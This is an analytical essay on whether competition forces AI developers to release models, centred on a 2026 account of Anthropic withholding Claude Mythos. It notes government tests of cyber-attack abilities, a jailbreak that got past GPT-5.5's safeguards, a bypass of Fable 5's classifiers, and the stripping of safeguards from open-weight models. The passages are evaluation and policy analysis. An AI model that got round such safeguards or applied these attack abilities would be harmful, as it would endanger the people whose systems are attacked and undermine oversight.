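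One firm's restraint can fail to prevent a rush to release AI, as happened in Claude's first year. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI had released ChatGPT quickly, partly because its leaders feared that competitors would release chatbots first. Anthropic was one of the few companies that could have done so, but it was waiting to release Claude.

### The lags compared

| Withheld system | First shown | Rival's match | Matching lag | What the first developer did |
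|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's face search | May 2011 | FindFace, early 2016 (one social network); Clearview AI, reported January 2020 | almost 5 years; more than 8½ years | Did not release it |
| GPT-2, full model | February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 months | Released it in November 2019, as planned |
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 4½ months | Ended the waiting list in September 2022 |
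| Imagen | May 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 3 months | Limited demonstrations announced in November 2022; image generation in Bard in February 2024 |
| LaMDA | May 2021 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 18 months | Opened Bard in March 2023 |
| Claude, first version | Not shown; trained in spring 2022 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | about 7 months from training | Released Claude in March 2023 |

Four of the six lags are shorter than a year, and all are shorter than AT&T's delay with the answering machine. The longest lag is also the oldest. Software is easier to copy than a telephone network, and AI researchers publish much of what they do. This evidence suggests that the matching premise mostly holds for AI systems of that period.

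The last column gives weaker support to the claim that developers are forced to release a system once a competitor matches it. ChatGPT clearly pushed Google into launching Bard, and Anthropic's explanation for releasing Claude also depended on what others had made public. But OpenAI's two releases might have happened at about the same time anyway, and Google never released its face search and was slow to release Imagen.

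### Would the rivals have got there anyway?

A short matching lag could mean that the rival was already building the same thing and would have finished it anyway, in which case secrecy would have gained the first developer almost nothing. Or the rival may have learned what to build from the first developer's announcement, and secrecy might then have kept the technology out of rivals' hands for much longer.

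The sociologist Robert Merton made the classic case that independent discovery is normal. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), he reported on 264 discoveries that two or more scientists had made separately. Most had two discoverers, and a few had as many as nine. He argued that even discoveries with a single known discoverer would usually have been made by others, who stopped when they read the published result and so left little trace of their work. On his account, a discovery comes when a field's knowledge and interests have made it ready, and the individual mostly affects who makes it first.

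The legal scholar Mark Lemley extended the idea from science to technology in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012). He examined the most celebrated inventions, including the steam engine, the telephone, the light bulb and the aeroplane, and found that several inventors had been working on nearly all of them at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. Some of the exceptions were lucky accidents, which nobody else could have been racing towards.

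The image generators fit this pattern. Google's team described DALL-E 2 as "concurrent work", and the dates support that description. Imagen appeared about seven weeks after DALL-E 2, which is hardly enough time to design, train and test such a system from scratch. Stable Diffusion's makers had published their latent diffusion method before either company's announcement. Stability AI said that the final model also drew on insights from DALL-E 2 and Imagen, so the announcements contributed something. But OpenAI could not have delayed a public image generator for long by keeping DALL-E 2 secret.

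By contrast, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, the much larger successor it described in May 2020, but never let outsiders download it while rivals were catching up. Ben Cottier found in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* that the AI company DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months, but that 23 months passed before Meta finished a deliberate replication and let researchers download it.

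According to Cottier, most other organisations were held up mainly by the cost of computing, and then by a shortage of people who could train models of that size. He estimated that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for Meta's copy two years later. DeepMind and Google already had the money, engineers and data, but they seem not to have known that making a language model very large would be so useful, or that the benefits were so predictable. They learned this for free from OpenAI's paper. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that sped rivals up.

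Cottier doubted that simultaneous invention played much part here. He estimated that if OpenAI had not published, someone else would have taken about six months to discover either a model with GPT-3's abilities or the regularities behind it. His 90% range was 1 to 18 months, so this is an informed guess, but even the upper end is a short delay. His claim also conflicts with Merton's less than it seems to, because a discovery that someone else would make six months later is still nearly a multiple.

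Google withheld LaMDA and Imagen, and OpenAI withheld GPT-2, but both companies published their methods. This earned them credit among researchers but also helped rivals catch up sooner. Anthropic avoided helping rivals in this way by not announcing the first Claude publicly, so its existence didn't set an example. Most of the lags in the table are for systems their developers had publicized, so a developer that kept its system secret might keep its lead longer.

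### Matches that nobody sees

Secrecy can also make a lag look longer than it was. DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3, but published it a year later, so it appeared to have taken 19 months to overtake GPT-3. Similarly, several groups had copies of GPT-2 for weeks or months before the public could download one. A company usually knows only what its rivals have shown, so it may misjudge what they have in the laboratory and how long it can wait to release its own system.

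A larger error runs in the opposite direction. People learn about a withheld technology mostly because someone else releases it and journalists then ask who had it first, so a system that no one matches usually stays unknown. Suppose developers withhold ten systems, and rivals match four of them after a year but none of the other six within a decade. A list of the well-known cases would contain only the four and show an average lag of one year, although most of the systems stayed unmatched for at least ten years.

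Merton's evidence has a related weakness. He set out to count multiple discoveries, and that count cannot show how many discoveries would have waited decades for a second discoverer. His argument about interrupted rivals partly addresses this, but only for cases in which someone left notes or later complained of being beaten. Lemley started from famous inventions instead, so he did not deliberately select multiples. But inventions become famous partly because many people wanted them, and widely wanted inventions attract several inventors at once.

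Statisticians who study patient survival handle this by keeping patients who are still alive in the data and marking their survival times as incomplete. Doing the same for withheld AI systems would require a list of everything companies have built and shelved, and no such list exists. Schmidt's remarks are a rare exception, because he announced Google's decision to withhold face search years before anyone had matched the product. In 2015, Google's face search would still have counted as a system that nobody had matched.

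## What happened when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos in 2026?

In April 2026 Anthropic published a long account of Claude Mythos, a model it had decided not to sell to the public. A government institute then ran the same tests on Mythos and its closest rival, so this is the best-measured case so far of a developer withholding a model.

### The restricted release

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos on 24 February. A data leak revealed the model's existence in March, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. On 7 April the company announced it as Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to selected partners.

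Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on Claude Mythos's abilities and risks, describes tests in which the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them without human help. This skill could help defenders repair software or help attackers break into it. Anthropic wrote that it had decided against a general release "largely due to these capabilities."

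No rule required this decision. A footnote states that it did not follow from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions Anthropic takes as its models become more capable. Anthropic had judged under that policy that the risk of catastrophe remained low.

The partners in the programme, Project Glasswing, were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software before others had a similar model. They included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that Anthropic offered $100 million in free use of its models and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

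Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reported that about 40 organisations had access to Mythos by the start of May, including 12 members of Glasswing. Anthropic had estimated that another company would take six to eighteen months to release a model with similar skills.

Anthropic did not plan to put Mythos Preview on general sale. It hoped to offer models of the same class to everyone once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try those safeguards on a weaker model first.

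Not everyone accepted the stated reason. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic on a podcast of using fear to promote the model, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Willison, a programmer with no stake in either company's sales, agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but thought the caution was justified this time. Maintainers of widely used free software had already described a sudden rise in good, AI-written reports of flaws.

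### The comparison with GPT-5.5

The lead was expected to last at least six months, but it lasted about three weeks. At the end of April, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

AISI had tested both models on separate security puzzles at four levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% on average and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI's previous model had scored 52.4%, and the best model Anthropic sold to the public 48.6%.

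AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a long attack from start to finish. It built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview, the first model to finish, did so in 3 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to show whether those two results reflect a real difference between the models. Two models that each had a 25% chance of finishing on every attempt would still get different totals in about four out of five such comparisons.

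Anthropic had continued to improve Mythos Preview, and in May AISI published results for a later version. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and gives GPT-5.5's result as 3 of 10 instead of 2. Two models that each had a 45% chance of finishing would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. A second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system, gives better evidence that Anthropic had moved ahead again. No model had completed it before, and the later Mythos did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

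### What the match did and did not mean

OpenAI had matched the version of Mythos that Anthropic announced in April, but not the one Anthropic had a few weeks later. The match also covered only one kind of skill, and the test conditions were easy. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, and the models weren't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The results suggest that both models could break into small, badly protected networks, but we can't tell from them whether either could defeat a well-defended one, or whether the two were equally good at science or programming.

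OpenAI also had not given the public everything that Anthropic was withholding. Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that GPT-5.5 was generally available. But OpenAI had put strict safeguards on the public version and gave only vetted defenders a version with fewer safeguards. In practice, the difference depended on how well those safeguards worked. AISI's researchers needed six hours to develop a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that worked on every malicious request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not check the final version because of a configuration problem.

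Three weeks is too short to design and train a frontier model, so OpenAI must have been well on its way before Anthropic's announcement. AISI thought the new skills were a by-product of general progress in reasoning, programming and working without supervision. If so, any strong enough general model will have them, even if its developer never set out to build a hacking tool. This fits Merton's account of multiple discoveries, and it means Anthropic could not have kept its lead for long by hiding Mythos.

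### OpenAI's restricted version and the release of Fable 5

OpenAI soon adopted a similar restriction, despite Altman's criticism. On 7 May it opened a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted people who protect critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). Unlike Anthropic, however, OpenAI was already selling a guarded version of the same model to everyone else.

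Anthropic did the same on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its partners. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic described as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. Fable 5 has additional safeguards called classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model answers it instead. The classifiers also check for attempts to train a competing model on Fable 5's answers.

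Anthropic deliberately made these safeguards too strict, so they also caught harmless questions, but more than 95% of sessions in early data never triggered them. Most customers using Fable 5 therefore had effectively the same model that Anthropic was still withholding from them under another name.

The public version had been available for three days when, on 12 June, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model. It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that weaker models already on the market could find the same flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter classifier. OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners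 at the government's request.

The order stopped Anthropic, but its closest rival, OpenAI, announced an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber on 22 June, while Mythos 5 was offline for all users. The updated model scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026).

By September Anthropic and OpenAI were both releasing their models in two tiers. Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). On the same day OpenAI announced that it would soon release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

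### When did Chinese and open-weight models catch up?

A match by an open-weight model would matter more than OpenAI's, because anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards.

In July AISI compared the leading open-weight models with older closed ones. The best open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.2, came out in June. It did about as well on individual security tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and got about as far in simulated attacks as one released nearly seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

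If that pattern held, an open-weight model would have equalled the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warned against this kind of projection. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large jumps, and we cannot infer from the earlier gap how quickly others could repeat them.

A stronger Chinese model appeared within weeks. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to let people download it by the end of the month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government testers, reports that Kimi K3 finished the 32-step network attack once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. Mythos Preview, the fairer comparison, averaged about 22 steps in April. The best American models by then averaged 28.5.

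| Model | Hardest separate tasks | 32-step attack finished | Second simulation finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | 68.6% | 3 of 10 | No |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 (3 of 10 in the May post) | No |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Not reported | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | Not reported | 1 of 10 | Not reported |

Kimi K3 did worse on a harder test, which used 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, but it never took full control of the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

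So no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview after three months, although one had come closer than Anthropic's estimate of six to eighteen months might suggest. By late October AISI had published no newer cyber test of an open-weight model, so its results don't settle whether a Chinese model reached the April level before December.

### Did competition force the release?

The matching premise held more strongly than in any of the earlier AI cases. OpenAI took about three weeks to match Mythos, while the shortest lag in those cases was three months. Even counting from February, when Anthropic's staff started using Mythos, the lag was about nine weeks.

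Anthropic's release of a public version in June is harder to explain. The company says its safeguards had become good enough. Its head of product management, Dianne Penn, told Fortune that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails".

Several facts support this. In April, before AISI published its comparison with GPT-5.5, Anthropic had made safeguards the condition for a wider release. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of people working on the problem by moving staff from other teams. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a jailbreak that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities without finding one, although AISI made some progress towards one in a short test.

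Other facts suggest commercial pressure. OpenAI had been selling a comparable model since April, and Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release Fable "both safely and quickly" and accepted safeguards that would block many harmless requests, because narrowing them first would have taken longer.

These explanations are compatible, since a company that is losing sales has a reason to build safeguards faster. Rivalry probably affected the release date, while the safeguards determined what Anthropic was willing to release. The two causes are harder to separate because Anthropic neither released Mythos without new safeguards after OpenAI caught up nor finished the safeguards and still waited. With the first Claude, by contrast, it had cited the narrowing gap with public models.

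A shortage of computing power may also have played a part. The Decoder noted that critics suspected this was the real reason for the slow rollout, and Anthropic's launch plan for Fable 5 gives the idea some support. Subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra cost for two weeks, but would then have to pay for it separately until the company had enough capacity. Fable 5 also cost less than half as much to use as Mythos Preview. If it also took less computing power to run, Anthropic could serve far more people with it in June than with Mythos Preview in April. But a shortage of computing power doesn't explain why the partners could use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity.

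The payoff premise held for only part of the system. Anthropic could block a few kinds of request and sell the rest, so it no longer had to choose between releasing everything and nothing. Most of the commercial value was in ordinary work such as programming, while most of the danger was in a small share of requests. Competition gave Anthropic a strong reason to sell access for ordinary work but much less reason to allow the dangerous requests, particularly because OpenAI was restricting them too. Penn said in June that there was no clear timeline for giving more vetted users access to Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

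For nearly three weeks in June, the government's order kept a finished and profitable product off the market, so the premise of no restraint did not hold during that time. The White House had also urged Anthropic in April not to give more organisations access to Mythos. The case offers little evidence about whether competition speeds up AI development. OpenAI's model was too far along to be a response to Mythos, and the later improvement in Mythos Preview might have happened without GPT-5.5.

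### What did the delay achieve?

The original partners got nine weeks with the model before the public could use anything built on it. The partners' head start over attackers using open-weight models lasted at least until July and probably longer. In early June Anthropic expanded Glasswing from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Most partners therefore had little time with the model before Fable 5 came out.

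Some repairs are easy to confirm. Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Willison traced the repair to 25 March, before Anthropic announced the model. The company reported finding thousands of serious flaws in all, but attackers can exploit a flaw until someone writes a repair and users install it. That work still depended heavily on people. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains a widely used program for transferring data, was already spending hours a day on security reports when Glasswing began. A longer head start would have helped people like him only if they could repair flaws faster than AI models found new ones.

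The delay also gave Anthropic time to build and test the classifiers. That may have been the delay's most useful result, because the classifiers apply to every user of Fable 5, while the partners' repairs protect only the software they examined. Neither the classifiers nor the repairs can protect a neglected network from someone who has downloaded a model as capable as Mythos and removed its safeguards.

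## Have other valuable technologies been held back?

Vinge named no real technology to support his claim that bans are futile. Researchers have since collected examples that seem to count against it, in which people left a technology alone even though they could have gained a great deal from it. If these examples hold up, they weaken the competition argument's premise that no one will show restraint.

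### Three resisted temptations

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, defines a resisted temptation as a case where an actor might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of harms that would mostly fall on others. Google's face search might fit this definition, but AT&T's answering machine would not, because AT&T was protecting its own revenue.

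The group finds candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading. It then picks promising ones and works out how much value people gave up and why. This method can show that restraint happens, but not how often, because the researchers look specifically for cases of it.

Jeffrey Heninger wrote the first three case studies, which appeared as AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). One concerns geoengineering, specifically spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Heninger estimated that this would cost $1–10 billion a year and produce global benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Until 2006, publishing about it was taboo, and only one or two papers appeared each year. After the scientist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo, the annual number passed 50 by 2009. Researchers then tried to run two outdoor experiments, but neither went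 ahead. Most climate scientists opposed the idea, which made funding scarce, and environmental groups campaigned against each experiment. Governments would not use the method without evidence that it was safe, and opponents blocked the experiments that could have provided it.

But the trillions would go to the whole world. Heninger put the net gain for a large country at around $10 billion a year and called the gain for an oil company marginal. A coastal city could protect itself as cheaply with levees. His figures also assume that the method works without serious side effects. Dakota Gruener wrote in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (2026) that nobody can yet say whether the world could ever use the method responsibly.

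Only some countries resisted nuclear power. France gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors. Italy closed all of its plants by 1990, after the Chernobyl disaster and a referendum, and 94% of voters rejected a return to nuclear power in 2011. In the United States, changing safety rules were the main obstacle. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s.

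AI Impacts estimates what the American rules cost. The country uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours of electricity a year. Suppose a fifth of that came from nuclear plants instead of coal, and looser rules made nuclear power $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. The direct saving would be

4 billion × 0.2 × $20 = $16 billion a year.

Cleaner air would also prevent up to 20,000 deaths a year. But replacing natural gas in the same way would save almost nothing in direct costs, and power companies were already switching from coal to gas. Between 2010 and 2022, coal's share of American electricity fell from 45% to 20%, while gas's share rose from 24% to 40%. Companies that might have built reactors therefore had a much weaker incentive than one would expect from the total.

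The third case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 38,000 people offered to take part, but researchers ran a challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts attributes the delay largely to the ethics boards that review medical research. A board takes the blame if it approves a trial that people come to see as unethical but gets little credit for a discovery, so it has reason to be cautious. PharmaVoice reports that only about 30 challenge trials begin each year, or 2% of trials for infectious diseases.

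Heninger calculated that challenge trials could have brought vaccines forward by two months, saving the United States $0.8–1.8 trillion. This estimate looks optimistic because it assumes that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020, yet he also reports that preparation takes at least eight months. If they had started in January 2020, when scientists published the virus's genome, they would have been ready in September at the earliest. A two-month trial would then have finished in November, the month Pfizer's ordinary trial produced its results.

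Heninger thought that Pfizer or Moderna could have made billions of dollars more by launching two months earlier. His colleague Rick Korzekwa was less sure, because demand for vaccines was not changing that fast. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Korzekwa wrote that the biggest reason to doubt all three cases was this uncertainty about who could capture the value. The potential gain might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

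### How unusual is restraint?

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that people who worried about AI were wrong to treat slowing a technology as a radical idea. Grace listed areas where safety or ethical concerns had greatly slowed research or use, including genetically modified food, human cloning and much of medicine. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with quite different cultures often settled on similar limits without signing a treaty.

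Grace also doubted that economic incentives are as strong as people assume, even when nobody is holding a technology back. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. No one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, though bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

The list includes technologies that people stopped and others that they only slowed, and Grace described their economic value as a guess. A delay of ten or twenty years counts against the claim that competition forces a quick release, but it does not show that the technology will never arrive.

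To the objection that a rival will go ahead anyway, Grace replied with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build a dangerous technology. Building costs 1, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a chance *p* of a disaster in which both lose 10 and nobody wins anything. The first player's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
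|---|---|---|
| Build | −1 − 10*p* | 9 − 20*p* |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

Grace set *p* at 50%. At that value, a player does better to build if the rival builds (−6 rather than −10) and to hold back if the rival holds back (0 rather than −1). With these payoffs, both players build if *p* is below 45%, and neither builds if it is above 90%. Between those values, each player wants to do whatever the other does, so communication and trust matter a great deal.

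The table's numbers are invented, and the median AI researcher in a survey that Grace cites put the chance of human extinction at only 5–10%. With the table's payoffs, a risk that low would lead to a race. But extinction is surely worse than losing a contest. If each player lost 170 in a disaster instead of 10, a risk of just over 5% would be enough to make holding back the better choice when the rival also held back. But a player who expected the rival to build would still build, because the danger would exist either way.

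Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, has compiled a longer list of cases of restraint, many of them military. Governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. A Soviet committee cancelled an early national computer network. In England, investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed the mills.

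Maas suspects that we underestimate how common restraint is, because weapons that were never built get little attention. People may also assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked. The same problem affects the record of withheld AI systems. His military cases are hard to reconcile with the views of Moravec and Vinge, who expected rivalry between states to be the strongest pressure of all. They are weaker evidence about companies, since most of these projects had no customers and some were too expensive or bad ideas. Maas doesn't claim that restraint over AI would be easy or wise.

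### Gene-edited babies

Heritable gene editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that the child can pass on to later generations. Unlike a radiological weapon, it has potential private buyers, since some parents would pay to spare a child a hereditary disease. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of edited twins, and he later went to prison for the work. Almost seven years passed before any company publicly announced plans to do the same, according to NPR (2025).

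US law has kept companies from selling heritable genome modification in the largest market. *The Wrong Way to Make Policy About Heritable Genome Modification* (Marcy Darnovsky, 2019) describes a clause that Congress added to a federal spending bill in 2015. The clause bars the US drug regulator from considering trials that involve embryos with heritable changes, so companies have no legal way to bring a product to market. More than 70 countries ban the practice, according to illuminem.

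The technology was not ready either. Undark (2026) reports that expert bodies have mostly concluded that the science is too immature and the social effects too uncertain. Demand may also be limited, because many at-risk couples can already use IVF to choose an embryo without the disease.

The ban is now under some pressure. Two American start-ups launched in 2025 to make gene-edited babies, but both soon closed, citing money problems and internal conflict, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. The founder of one then started Origin Genomics, which was still testing its method on cells in September 2026, according to *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026). The Independent reports that a third start-up, Preventive, has raised $30 million from investors including OpenAI's Sam Altman. The company is exploring work in the United Arab Emirates, where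 embryo editing is legal, KQED reports.

Vinge would have predicted a move abroad, although it has been slow. Bans and stigma have held for years without a global treaty. But no company has yet tested them with a safe, finished product, which is what an AI developer with a new model has.

### Why organisations abandon AI systems

Organisations also abandon AI systems, often for mundane reasons. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) reviewed about 160 academic papers, news reports and other documents and sorted the reasons for abandoning AI systems into six groups. They counted how often each group appeared in two sets of cases. One set was 91 abandoned systems from a public database of AI incidents. The other came from a survey of 28 practitioners, who described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and 5 that they thought their organisations should have stopped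 building but didn't.

| Reason | Incident database (91 cases) | Survey (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns, such as bias or privacy | 81 | 3 |
| Objections from users, staff, experts or campaigners | 45 | 8 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 | 1 |
| Problems in development, such as poor data or performance | 23 | 14 |
| Organisational reasons, such as changed priorities or unwilling customers | 10 | 9 |
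| Lack of money, skills, time or computing power | 4 | 9 |

The two columns differ so much mainly because their cases came from different sources. The database collects scandals, and 85% of its abandoned systems were already in use when their owners withdrew them. The survey included many projects that had not yet launched, when the main questions were whether the system worked and was worth the money. One organisation stopped building its own language model partly because buying one was easier. The survey is tiny and its respondents volunteered, so we can't use it to estimate how common each reason is.

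Even when ethics played a part in withdrawing a technology, the public explanation could emphasize cost. Critics worried that Alpaca, a language model from Stanford, would spread misinformation, but in its statement about the withdrawal, the university mentioned only the cost of keeping the model running. Some withdrawals were partial. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept running them in Pittsburgh.

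These findings support Grace's point that people leave many possible technologies unbuilt. They are weaker evidence that companies hold back valuable ones, because most of the surveyed projects had technical problems. A developer with a working frontier model and waiting customers has few of these reasons to stop.

### The conditions for restraint

A defender of the competition argument can explain away much of this record. Whoever paid for geoengineering would have received little of the benefit, and few could have carried it out anyway. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the climate. Nobody can build a nuclear power station in secret. Gene-edited babies and deliberately infecting volunteers disturb many people, and a drug company that broke the rules to infect volunteers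 might not have survived the scandal.

These replies are largely right, but they also indicate when restraint is likely to work.

| Condition that helped | Examples | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever acts captures little of the benefit | Geoengineering | No. Developers charge for access. |
| Few actors are capable | Geoengineering, nuclear power | Partly. Few firms can train a frontier model, but others follow within months. |
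| Outsiders can see the activity | Nuclear power | Partly. Data centres are visible, but the work inside them is not. |
| A gatekeeper with no share in the profits can refuse | Challenge trials, gene editing | Rarely. The US order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 lasted less than three weeks. |
| Scientists or the public feel strong disapproval | Gene editing, geoengineering before 2006 | Not for AI in general, though more so for uses such as identifying strangers. |
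| A tolerable substitute exists | Gas instead of nuclear power, ordinary vaccine trials | Partly. Customers can use an older or more restricted model. |
| Blocking use also slows development | Nuclear power | Only weakly, because developers can use their own models. |

AI fails the first condition most clearly. Korzekwa noted in 2023 that Microsoft had recently invested $10 billion in OpenAI. That is more than 300 times what Preventive has raised for gene editing. He also doubted that a taboo could work as it had in geoengineering, because many researchers have already built careers in AI. Regulators would find it hard to tell a data centre that is training a dangerous model from one that is updating a search engine.

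Restraint can also fade. Stardust, a company developing particles to reflect sunlight, has raised $75 million and wants governments as customers, as Jamie Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, reported. More than 250 people attended a geoengineering summit in Iceland in October 2026, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). Amazon and Bill Gates are investing in small nuclear reactors, and American public approval of nuclear power has risen, an opponent of the technology concedes in Common Dreams. Money can't be the whole explanation, though. Make Sunsets, a start-up that began releasing balloons of sulphur dioxide in 2022, had only 13 months of cash left in December 2026, according to Karin Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*

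Most of these conditions matter for holding back a whole technology for decades. Withholding one model for a few months while selling others requires much less, so Anthropic could withhold Mythos without a taboo or a treaty. Stopping AI progress by restricting sales would be far harder, because a developer can keep learning from a model it never sells. Nuclear engineers, by contrast, usually learn to build cheaper reactors by building more of them, so the American rules that halted construction also kept the technology expensive.

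## Does release still pay when a model can help build its successor?

An AI model that can write code, generate training data and run experiments can help its developer build the next model even if it is never released, whereas an unsold disk drive earns its maker nothing. Such models are the hardest case for the payoff premise, that releasing a system earns more than withholding it. Whether release still pays depends on what the developer gives up by selling the model and how long it can manage without the money.

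### What selling a model costs its developer

A chip serving customers can't run experiments at the same time. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing power in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and Anthropic estimates that less than a third went to serving customers.

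Anthropic's revenue in the same six months was about $16.3 billion, based on quarterly figures in *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. That is more than $5 for every dollar spent on computing to serve customers. This is an average, and extra capacity might have earned less. Still, Anthropic used most of its chips for research, so it presumably expected research to be worth more in the long run than serving more customers. It did not have chips to spare. In the spring, it made subscribers use up their allowances faster during weekday peak hours, according to *AI #162*, a weekly news review.

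A release also helps rivals. The GPT-3 paper showed DeepMind and Google what was worth building, and a product on public sale reveals more than a paper does. Competitors can study its behaviour and train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation that Fable 5's classifiers are meant to catch. Rivals can't distil an unreleased model unless they steal it. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, from the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, says the biggest drawback of release is plausibly that it helps other developers' research and so shrinks the leader's lead. The piece tentatively favours release anyway because of the benefits to society.

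Turning a model into a product also takes work. According to the AI newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, for automated safety testing before launching GPT-5.6 Sol. At a dollar or two per hour, that is around $1 million, which is trivial for OpenAI. The launch also required weeks of attacks by human testers. Those weeks probably matter more than the computing bill, because they use up part of any lead over rivals and occupy people who could be working on the next model.

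### A worked comparison

Suppose a developer has just finished a new model and has a block of chips free for one month. It could use the chips to serve customers or to do research that would let it finish the next model sooner. Each day saved is worth $60 million to the developer. These figures are illustrative.

| Use of the block for one month | Value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Selling access to the old model | 400 |
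| Selling access to the new model | 500 |
| Research without the new model (next model 5 days sooner) | 300 |
| Research with the new model's help (next model 10 days sooner) | 600 |

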